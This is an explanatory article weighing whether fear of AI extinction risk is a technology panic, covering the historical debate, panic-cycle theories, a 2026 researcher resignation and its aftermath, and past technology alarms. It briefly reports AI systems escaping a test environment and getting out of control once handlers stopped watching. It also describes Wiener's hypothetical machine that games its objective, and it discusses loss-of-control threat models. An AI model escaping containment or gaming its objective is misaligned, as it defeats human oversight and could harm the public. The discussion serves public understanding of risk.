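# Is fear of AI a technology panic? The argument from technophobia and the argument that the danger grows over time

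## What is each side claiming?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that would otherwise take human thought, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing a program. Almost since the field began, some of its researchers have worried that such machines could one day escape human control and harm humanity as a whole. A danger of that size is usually called an existential risk, meaning the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Even a terrible war or depression does not qualify if people recover from it.

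Many people think this worry about AI deserves little weight because new machines have always frightened somebody and the fright has passed. People who take the worry seriously often reply that the absence of trouble so far proves little, since today's systems may not pose this danger but future ones may. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments, partly because both treat four claims as one, even though the claims need different evidence.

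| Claim | Content | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | People fear AI because they are averse to what is new | Studies of who is afraid, and why |
| Historical | Past alarms about technology were false, so this one probably is too | The record of past alarms, and how closely AI resembles those cases |
| Near-term | Present AI systems cannot destroy or cripple humanity | Tests of present systems, and incidents involving them |
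| Growth | Later, more capable systems could | Trends in capability, and arguments about how people might lose control |

A fact can settle one of these claims without affecting the others. Suppose a survey found that the people most afraid of AI were also the people who most dislike self-checkout tills. That would support the psychological claim but have no bearing on what an AI system can do.

### Phobia and panic

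Critics who make the psychological claim usually do so by labelling people who worry about AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) lists many of these labels, including "technophobic", "paranoid" and "luddite". He likens the sceptics to people who deny climate change, and he also explains their doubts psychologically. He argues that AI researchers have careers and stock options at stake, that they are as prone as anyone to optimism about their own risks, and that the thought of a machine cleverer than they are may wound their self-regard. Anyone who discounts a belief because of the motives behind it would therefore have to discount both the worry about AI and the scepticism.

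Technophobia is fear of or aversion to new technology that is out of proportion to the evidence of danger, though not everyone uses the word that way. Odai Khasawneh, who reviewed the literature in 2018, defined it as an irrational fear or anxiety in response to a technology that changes a person's normal way of doing a job or task. The American Heritage Dictionary has only "fear of or aversion to technology", which leaves open whether the fear is well founded, and some writers hold that it sometimes is. Calling someone a technophobe therefore doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger. They may be right under the dictionary's definition, and Khasawneh's applies only if their fear is irrational, which can't be shown without examining the danger itself. Khasawneh's definition also fits this case rather badly, because someone who fears human extinction decades from now is not reacting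 to a change in how they do a job or task.

Unlike a phobia, which is one person's fear, a panic spreads through a public. Sociologists use the term "moral panic", which Stanley Cohen popularized in 1972, for a wave of alarm about a group or practice that people come to see as a threat to society's values. The alarm is out of proportion to the threat. A technology panic, or technopanic, is a similar wave of alarm about a new technology. It exceeds the harm that the technology causes, and later it fades.

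Nobody can check whether an alarm fits that definition while it is still going on. An observer in 2026, for example, can't see whether present fears exceed the harm that AI will do over the next thirty years. Calling a current alarm a technology panic is therefore a prediction, and it has to rest on other evidence, normally the historical claim.

The historical claim is that people raised many alarms about new technology, that most of the harms they predicted did not happen, and that AI resembles those cases closely enough for their record to apply to it. Writers often stop after the first of these points. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), which introduced *Fortune* readers to computers, begins with the ancient idea that human devices might destroy their makers, and mentions the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*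 traces today's warnings back to the 1950s. These examples show that the fear is old, but an old fear may be a recurring mistake or a correct warning about a danger that has not yet arrived.

David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, called the prospect of AI destroying jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026). His remark came nearer to the full argument because it appealed to how things turned out. But he was talking about employment, and good employment figures would not show that extinction is unlikely.

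### Calm about today, worry about later

The near-term claim and the growth claim are about machines, not about the people who fear them. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made both claims in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He wrote that in all his years of designing software and processors, he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because the ability to think was so plainly absent. The possibility had always seemed very far off. Yet he also warned that robots, along with genetic engineering and molecular-scale machines, might cause human extinction. He thought computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 were likely by 2030, and that this might be enough for an intelligent robot.

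A person can accept both claims, because they concern different levels of AI capability. Let *h*(*c*) be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year when the best existing systems have capability *c*, where capability means what a system can do when somebody sets it to a task. The near-term claim is that *h*(*c*) is close to zero at today's value of *c*. The growth claim is that *h*(*c*) is well above zero at some higher value that developers may reach. Concluding that the risk will always be small requires a further premise, either that capability will stop rising before it reaches the dangerous range or that *h*(*c*) stays close to zero however far capability rises. People have defended each of these premises, and the real disagreement is about them.

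The near-term claim concerns only existential harm, so someone can accept it and still think present AI is harmful in other ways. Yampolskiy describes the software of 2021 as below human level in general intelligence but already hazardous in specific areas, such as privacy, discrimination, crime and armed conflict.

Yampolskiy concedes a weakness in the growth claim, which is that nobody can test superintelligent systems (those far beyond human ability) because they do not exist. He regards doubt about existing systems as denial, but accepts that doubt about superintelligent ones can reasonably be called scepticism. The claim also does not say when the danger will arrive. Some people accept that advanced AI would be dangerous but think working on the problem now is a waste, since such machines may be centuries away.

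### The dispute up to 2023

People have treated fear of thinking machines as something to diagnose since at least Isaac Asimov, who called the public's dread of robots the "Frankenstein complex" in the robot stories he published from 1940 on. In those stories the fear is mostly mistaken, because Asimov gave his robots built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being. Anyone who applies the phrase to real machines assumes that somebody has solved the same safety problem outside fiction.

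The computing pioneer Alan Turing raised the matter outside fiction in May 1951, in the BBC radio talk *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951). He said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, and wondered where that would leave them. He called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, and said that if it came at all, it would come within the next millennium. In a lecture to a Manchester society at about the same time, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (Turing, 1951), he said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he added, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as they do in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Half a century before Joy, Turing was calm about the machines of his day but uneasy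 about later ones. He also made a psychological claim, that intellectuals would resist because they feared for their jobs.

The fullest early exchange took place in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, opened it with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers by using a record of past games to revise the weight it gave each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

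Wiener feared that a machine may finish its task before its operators understand what it is doing, in which case their power to switch it off is of little use. He also feared that a machine would follow its instructions too literally. He imagined a learning machine that prepares for nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

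Wiener then stated the growth claim almost in its modern form. He wrote that the machines of Butler's time were far less hazardous because they supplied only power and did no thinking. As machines become more efficient and work at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer". Wiener did not think it was close, and he expected that for a long time at least there would always be some level at which the brain was better. But he was less calm about the present than Turing, because he thought simple automata were probably already in use for push-button war.

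Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it produces only what people put into it. Its apparent intentions are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. This goes well beyond the near-term claim. If Samuel was right, the danger does not grow as machines improve, because even the best machine anyone ever builds will still be an instrument of somebody's purposes.

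Samuel's reply is strong against the idea of a machine that rebels, but much weaker against Wiener's war game, in which the machine follows its instructions to the letter and the instructions cause the disaster. Samuel himself allows for subsidiary intentions, which is close to Wiener's worry, because a programmer can lay down a rule without foreseeing everything that follows from it. Samuel's tone had changed somewhat years later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on another of Wiener's papers, he wrote of the professor's "later obsession with the dangers of automation", a remark more about Wiener than about machines.

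By the time of Joy's essay, the standard charge was Luddism, after the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. Joy was disturbed by a passage about people drifting into dependence on machines until they could no longer switch them off. He had read it with some sympathy before turning the page and finding that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy wrote that Kaczynski was "clearly a Luddite, but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument", an objection that also applies to the psychological claim. He added that he was no Luddite himself and that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably.

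Bill Joy answered the historical claim by arguing that the new technologies, unlike the old ones, can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but a self-replicating robot or organism can become many, and the people who release it need no rare materials or large facilities. Self-replication may not be the relevant difference for AI, but it is the right kind of answer because it gives a reason why the record of earlier technologies might not apply. His remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up certain lines of research altogether.

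Some critics called this neo-Luddism. Max More, a futurist, attacked relinquishment as unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) and accused Joy of ignoring earlier work. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected in 2001 that he had focused too narrowly on technology and left out how societies respond to it. Joy reports that others who knew of the dangers dismissed them as nothing new, but having heard a warning before is not a reason to ignore it.

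Some specialists were sceptical too. In 2009 a panel of the main American scientific society for AI, whose conclusions Yampolskiy quotes, was doubtful overall about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panel was judging the growth claim itself. Later assurances were only that AI was no imminent threat, so someone who believed the growth claim could have agreed with them.

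The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, set up an annual Luddite Award. The ten nominees for 2015 included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, and a paper industry that opposed electronic labelling (ITIF, 2015). The "alarmists" won with 27 percent of a public vote, and ITIF's announcement named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking (ITIF, 2016). The previous year's main winner was the group of states that barred Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers.

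ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite and called them pioneers of science and technology. He complained that talk of doom holds back investment in AI by frightening the public and policymakers. That may be so, but even a true warning can frighten investors, so his complaint doesn't settle any of the four claims. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* objected that not all innovation is good. The insult also rests on shaky history. The original Luddites were skilled users of textile technology, as Fortune (2023) points out, and they opposed industrialists who were taking away their livelihood.

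In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, signed it too. After that it was hard to maintain that only people unfamiliar with the technology feared it. The statement gave no date, probability or argument, so it did not settle whether the signatories were right, and a person could sign it while believing that every AI system of the time was harmless. Critics could still suspect other motives, such as publicity, or return to the historical claim. The dispute resumed in the autumn of 2026.

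## Why do some people call fear of AI a technology panic?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. In a post that PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) reprints, he wrote that both companies were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and gave his own estimate, which covers a longer period: a chance above 10 percent that AI kills all humans by 2036.

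The warning had hardly changed in three years, but the public response had, and critics called that response a panic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements of the same kind since 2023. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

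### How a panic unfolds

The policy analyst Adam Thierer set out much of the theory behind this charge when people were still worried about the internet. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, starts with the appeal to fear, in which a speaker describes a frightening outcome, asserts that a technology will cause it unless somebody intervenes, and concludes that the authorities must restrict the technology. The claim that the technology will cause the outcome needs evidence, but a frightened audience may not ask for any. Thierer illustrates this with the claim that violent media make children violent.

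Thierer calls an intense wave of alarm about technology a technopanic. In the related habit of threat inflation, officials, campaigners and experts stir up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. He blames generational differences, nostalgia, the market for bad news, and interest groups that gain from restrictions. He argues that the result is regulation that comes too early and rests on false assumptions.

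Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply the account to AI. They trace alarm in the press from a *New York Times* columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 to a *Time* cover that June with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". They also list signs of a technopanic mentality, such as quasi-religious language, repeated allusions to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping control of research, and silence about the downsides of such control. This explains well why headlines grew wilder. But every sign on the list concerns how people write or what they propose, and people can write hysterically about a real danger.

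Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors accept this, and say the label doesn't mean the technology is harmless. Their definition, from Thierer's article, covers intense public, political and academic responses to a new technology, whether or not they are excessive. By that definition there was an AI technopanic in September 2026, even if Coxon was right. Whether it was a technology panic in the stricter sense depends on the size of the harm, which researchers can measure for violent games but not yet for extinction.

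The best-known version of the argument adds a timetable. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of ITIF, the think tank behind the Luddite Award, drew up a "privacy panic cycle" in 2015 from cases that ran from early portable cameras to drones. In May 2023 Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, applied the cycle to AI systems that produce text, images and music. It has four stages:

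- Trusting beginnings. Only inventors and specialists know the tool. Campaigners raise the alarm about imaginary harms, since they have no real ones to point to, and the public and press start to believe them.
- Rising panic. Politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws, threatened industries join in, and journalists compete for the most outrageous story.
- Deflating fears. People use the tool, find that they like it and stop listening, apart from brief "micropanics" over a scandal or a new feature.
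- Moving on. People mock the old fears, and the alarmists find a newer technology.

People who call fear of AI a technology panic point to earlier fears about printed books, recorded sound and film. American newspapers of the late nineteenth century blamed novels for suicides and murders, but by the early twentieth century the remaining critics warned only about the dangers of reading in bed. In 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro placed generative AI at "rising panic" and advised legislators to wait until the hysteria had passed.

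Familiarity drives the cycle. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* provides independent support for this, reporting that personal experience with a technology lowers people's belief that it corrupts the young. Fears that AI will ruin essay-writing or degrade art fit this pattern quite well, because daily use will show whether they are right. Fear of extinction fits it badly, because finding a chatbot helpful teaches someone almost nothing about whether people could control a far more capable system.

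The cycle also fails to predict who is afraid. If familiarity ends alarm, the people who build AI should be the calmest. Picardo (2026), in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, notes that they are, unusually, among those raising the alarm most loudly. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panic Mongers Have Pivoted to AI* identifies some people who behave as the last stage predicts, chiefly Tristan Harris, who campaigned against social media before he turned to AI. But Hinton had worked on AI for decades and did not come to the issue from an earlier technology scare.

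Grady and Castro count Bill Joy's 2000 essay as a panic that passed, because *Wired* followed it eight years later with a more measured article. But Joy was writing about machines he expected by about 2030, so it's hard to see how anything could have refuted him by 2008.

Picardo's model, the moral panic, is older than either of these accounts. Stanley Cohen developed it from the scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at English seaside towns in 1964. In his account, once a group or condition looks threatening, the media present it in a stylized and exaggerated way, and editors, clergy and politicians take moral positions. Accredited experts then offer diagnoses and remedies, after which the trouble fades or changes. Cohen called the people who are blamed "folk devils".

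In the AI case, the media stage and the experts are easy to identify, but the folk devil is harder to find. The Mods and Rockers were young people with little power to defend themselves, while the people most likely to be cast as villains over AI run some of the richest companies in the world, and several of them have also warned of the danger. Other work applies Cohen's model to technology mainly through fears for the young. *Social media and moral panics* names penny dreadfuls, pinball machines and comic books as earlier causes of similar alarm. It also argues that digital platforms make panics more likely, which fits this episode, since it began with a post on X. Late in life, Cohen warned that calling something a moral panic does not imply that the thing is imaginary.

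In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies how digital technology affects young people, describes how research on new technologies keeps starting over. She begins with studies of radio "addiction" among American children around 1940. In her cycle, the public grows anxious about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists to investigate. The scientists start from scratch because they lack a theory that carries over from the last technology. By the time they have solid evidence, the public has moved on to a newer device, and the cycle repeats.

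Orben explains why research keeps arriving too late to guide policy. That may well happen with AI, since researchers need time to study systems that developers replace within months. But slow evidence is not a reason to be calm, because late research wastes some effort if a technology is harmless and leaves people exposed if it is dangerous.

### Why this danger would frighten people anyway

Panic models describe how alarm spreads through a society. Psychologists who study risk have tried to explain why certain dangers alarm people so much, and AI has nearly all the features they identified.

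Paul Slovic summarized this work in *Perception of Risk* (1987). When laypeople rate hazards on many qualities, two factors account for most of the variation in their ratings. "Dread risk" is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. These factors help explain why laypeople and experts disagree about risk. Among thirty activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts, who judged mostly by expected deaths, ranked it twentieth.

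A machine that escapes control and kills everyone would presumably score near the top on both factors, so people would fear it strongly even if its probability were tiny. Their fear is therefore weak evidence that the probability is high, though it isn't evidence that the probability is low. Catastrophic potential is a real property of a hazard as well as a cause of dread, and Slovic thought laypeople often had legitimate concerns that the experts' death counts left out. Many experts also share laypeople's dread of AI.

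Coxon's predecessors described the same dreadful outcome to much smaller audiences, so the reach of his post needs another explanation. Lichtenberg's is the "availability cascade", an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Each person who voices a fear makes it easier for others to think of it, so it seems more plausible, and more people voice it. An early post may start the cascade by crossing some threshold of visibility for a trivial reason, such as the timing of an algorithm.

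He also thinks the audience was ready. Opinion had turned against data centres earlier in 2026, and in a Reuters/Ipsos survey 64 percent said building them rapidly was not a good thing. In July, OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment, so part of the new attention may have been a response to events. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, a point many critics of the panic leave out. A hundred million views did not make Coxon's claim more credible than Sharma's, and the arbitrary way such numbers arise doesn't make it less credible.

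Sunstein also described "probability neglect", the tendency of people feeling a strong emotion to focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how likely it is. One experiment he cites asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 percent and only $10 when it was 99 percent. With a $20 fine in place of the shock, the medians were $1 and $18, much closer to what the odds would justify.

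Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes a similar complaint about AI. It argues that once extinction is a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable, even though the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. People do neglect probability if they would demand the same halt to AI whether the risk was 10 percent or one in a million. But those who demand it because they believe Hubinger's figure are relying on a probability, so critics have to dispute that figure.

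The same article offers a model of how to have that argument. In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. They were working with well-understood physics, and no comparable calculation exists for AI. They also investigated the danger before they tested the bomb, rather than treating the absence of proof as permission to go ahead. For both reasons, the precedent supports the sceptics less than the headline suggests.

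### The replies of September 2026

Some of the writers who called the reaction to Coxon a panic gave reasons to do with AI, while others cited only the pattern of past alarms. The clearest example of the second group is the political scientist John Mueller. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026), published on 18 September, lists prominent people who predicted the end of civilization. A British prime minister expected the next war to destroy European civilization, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said a strategic nuclear war was unavoidable. According to Mueller, alarm then moved to Japan, China and terrorism, and the alarmists were finally "left with AI".

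The essay gives no reason to think that AI in particular is safe. Most of its cases concern war between states, which is an odd comparison for a technology that might act without orders. Mueller also approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial saying that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If restraint saved people from nuclear war, the warnings about it were not false alarms. His sharpest remark about the 10 percent estimate is that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists can claim they were 90 percent right. He is correct that survival could not refute such a forecast, but that makes it hard to check, not wrong.

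In *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, published the same day, the conservative columnist Josh Hammer (2026) compares the alarm to the Salem witch trials and calls it "digital COVID". He cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity", and describes this as a sea change since December 2025. But the December poll measured support for data centres, so the two polls can't show a change in the same opinion. Hammer accepts that some regulation is necessary and that AI raises valid concerns, such as a chatbot telling a troubled girl how to harm herself. His only comment on extinction is that the panic is baseless.

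James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. The paper calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. It assumes that the claims of doom are false, then asks why people make them. Lewis believes that nuclear war is the template for these fears. He also says that nuclear weapons posed a real existential threat, so by his own account at least one fear of technological catastrophe was sound.

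Other writers who use the pattern are more careful with it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI in a long series of techno-apocalypses, but accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation. It also finds no popular fear of technological doom in the early Industrial Revolution. That counts against the claim in TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* that every new technology brings an overblown existential panic. The column nonetheless concedes that warnings from AI's own creators are new and worth watching. A *New York Times* essay retold in Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* groups fear of AI with fears about climate change and Covid, and predicts that some of these panics will prove more far-sighted than others.

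Michael Lind does give a reason that concerns AI itself. Writing on 24 September in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that there is no "one" AI. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, and thinks existing laws, with some modification, are adequate for each. This is a serious argument about how to regulate a faulty medical program or a fraudulent chatbot, but it is weaker against Hubinger's fear of a single very capable system, or many copies of one, that people cannot control in any sector. Courts punish companies after the damage is done, which would be impossible after an extinction.

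*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) makes the fullest case about AI itself. Its columnist relies on Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments. Vermeer regards predictions of extinction as "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everyone's death. He and his colleagues had examined nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as possible routes to extinction. They concluded that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints, although they could not rule it out. The columnist adds that the systems that got out of control in 2026 did so because their handlers encouraged the behaviour and stopped watching.

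Vermeer's objection weakens any precise estimate, including Hubinger's, but it weakens a confident estimate near zero just as much. The constraints are better evidence because they identify what an AI system would need to be able to do, and researchers can check whether later systems get closer to doing it. Handlers who have stopped watching a system may not have much control over it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon, but he also called the account "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. The word "panic" tends to hide the fact that someone can, like Marcus, reject the timing without rejecting the danger.

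The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and argues from the nature of intelligence. In the blogger Scott Alexander's restatement, Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If so, nobody can extrapolate from today's systems to an all-powerful one. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will at some point surpass human beings. The reply addresses the claim that intelligence cannot grow along a scale, but leaves open how far a very intelligent machine would get without slow experiments.

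### Would the cycle have caught a true alarm?

A model for telling panics from sound warnings must give different results for each. The ozone layer is a fair test. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the loss, so the harm was imaginary by Grady and Castro's description. Newspapers took up the warning, politicians proposed restrictions, and manufacturers disputed the science. An observer using the cycle in 1975 would have classified the warning as a rising panic and advised legislators to wait, even though it was correct.

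Fear of novels faded while people went on reading them, whereas fear for the ozone layer faded after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that were damaging it. People can see this difference only in hindsight, but they use the cycle model to give advice while the alarm is still going on.

Hammer objects to the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates during Covid. Even if he is right about all of them, the disease killed 7 million people in three years by the figure Lewis uses, so a response can be excessive even when the danger is serious.

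Probability theory shows how little the signs of panic can prove. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an alarm is false, after someone has seen the signs, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(signs | false alarm) / P(signs | true alarm).

Suppose, for illustration, that lurid headlines and hasty bills accompany 90 percent of false alarms and 80 percent of true ones. If false and true alarms are equally likely to begin with, seeing these signs raises the probability of a false alarm from 50 to only about 53 percent. The signs would be strong evidence of a false alarm only if true alarms seldom produced them, and none of the panic models shows that.

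The cycle also has no fixed length, which makes it hard to refute. Grady and Castro put generative AI at "rising panic" in 2023, and by September 2026 fear had grown. That is compatible with a panic that has yet to peak, but also with a danger that people are slowly beginning to recognize. In their account of printed books, people were complaining about the spread of print by 1817, and the hysteria did not peak until the second half of the 19th century. By that precedent, AI could stay at the same stage for decades without proving the model wrong.

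## How often have past alarms about new technology been wrong?

Nobody has compiled a full list of past alarms about technology, so nobody knows what share were wrong. Researchers have studied parts of the record, though, and the answer seems to depend heavily on the kind of harm. Predictions of moral ruin or permanent mass unemployment have mostly failed, but warnings that a particular substance was dangerous have often been right, including some that critics later dismissed as scares.

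A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that did not occur and would not have occurred even if nobody had taken precautions. The second condition makes no difference for warnings about the bicycle, because people took almost no precautions against it. It matters a great deal for warnings about nuclear war, which precautions may have prevented.

### The bicycle, grey goo and famine

In the 1890s doctors and journalists warned of "bicycle face", a permanently strained expression supposedly caused by the effort of keeping one's balance. Victorians worried about women in particular, and according to TechCentral.ie they also expected cycling to drive women mad. The evidence was little more than anecdote. Millions of people took up cycling without developing the condition, and the warning died out.

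Grey goo is harder to classify. In a 1986 book, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that copy themselves until they consume all life on earth. He gave the idea two paragraphs, and no experiment supported it. It became a media event after the future King Charles asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to investigate the dangers of nanotechnology. By 2004 Drexler wished he had never coined the term. According to TechCentral.ie, a Cambridge professor of nanotechnology called the scenario "about as viable as time travel", and the Society concluded that it lay too far in the future to concern regulators.

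The professor apparently thought self-replicating nanomachines were close to impossible, whereas the Society concluded only that they were remote. Anyone who expected grey goo in the early 2000s was wrong. But nobody has built such a machine, so nobody has seen whether one would spread out of control. People who list grey goo among the failed alarms are counting a forecast whose conditions never arose.

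In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". His evidence was that the populations of poor countries were growing faster than their food supply. Over the next decade, farmers across Asia adopted high-yielding wheat and rice, and harvests grew faster than the population. There were terrible famines, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, but far fewer people died than Ehrlich had predicted.

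Ehrlich's warning was wrong even if plant breeders acted because they feared famine, since he had said that no programme could work. Their motive would be a defence only if he had warned that people would starve unless somebody raised yields. His book is also an odd item in a list of technology panics, because his mistake was to expect too little of technology.

### Lead, asbestos and the ozone layer

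In 1923 American companies began selling petrol with added lead, which stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. The next year Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that the public would suffer too, and that the harm would build up so slowly that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before governments noticed. A committee that advised the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban.

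Henderson was right about the harm and about the delay. From the 1970s on, studies linked lead in children's bodies to lower intelligence scores. The United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on the case.

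The delay was even longer with asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers, and a medical inspector using a microscope found jagged, glass-like particles in it. Britain introduced its first rules for the industry in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that workplace exposure kills more than 200,000 people a year.

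Deane and Henderson could point to people who were already ill, but the chemists who warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer had only laboratory chemistry and a calculation. Their warning proved too mild. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, far larger than the losses anyone had predicted. Ehrlich also had a plausible mechanism, so that alone does not make a warning reliable, but other scientists could measure the chemists' mechanism in the air.

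### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

A warning about a technology is a false alarm only if the technology would have done almost no harm without precautions. Once people have taken precautions, however, they can observe only the harm that still occurs. That harm could be low because the danger was imaginary or because the danger was real and the precautions worked. Telling these apart requires evidence about how much harm the technology would have done without the precautions.

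The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the popular example. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, so engineers warned that banking, payroll and power systems might fail at midnight on New Year's Eve. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little broke. Zachary Loeb noted in a 2024 essay, listed on the history website Bunk, that Y2K has since become a punchline.

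Sceptics point out that Italy and some other countries prepared late and spent little on the year 2000 bug, yet had few failures. This evidence is relevant because it comes from places that took fewer precautions, but it is weakened by the fact that late starters could buy software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. Some faults that engineers missed did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women a false estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The bug was therefore real and needed fixing, although the predictions of widespread collapse were probably exaggerated.

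The evidence is better for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some of these experiments. One of their fears was that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under safeguards. These included the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and no known epidemic followed.

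Some people regard Asilomar as a model of successful caution and others as a false alarm. Later evidence suggests it was a false alarm, at least about the experiments that most worried the biologists. American researchers deliberately put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious there than in the ordinary virus. Officials then relaxed the rules step by step, and the expected harm still did not appear. Relaxing a precaution gradually is about the best way to test whether it is needed. But nobody had run these experiments in 1974, so the pause may have been reasonable even though the danger turned out to be small.

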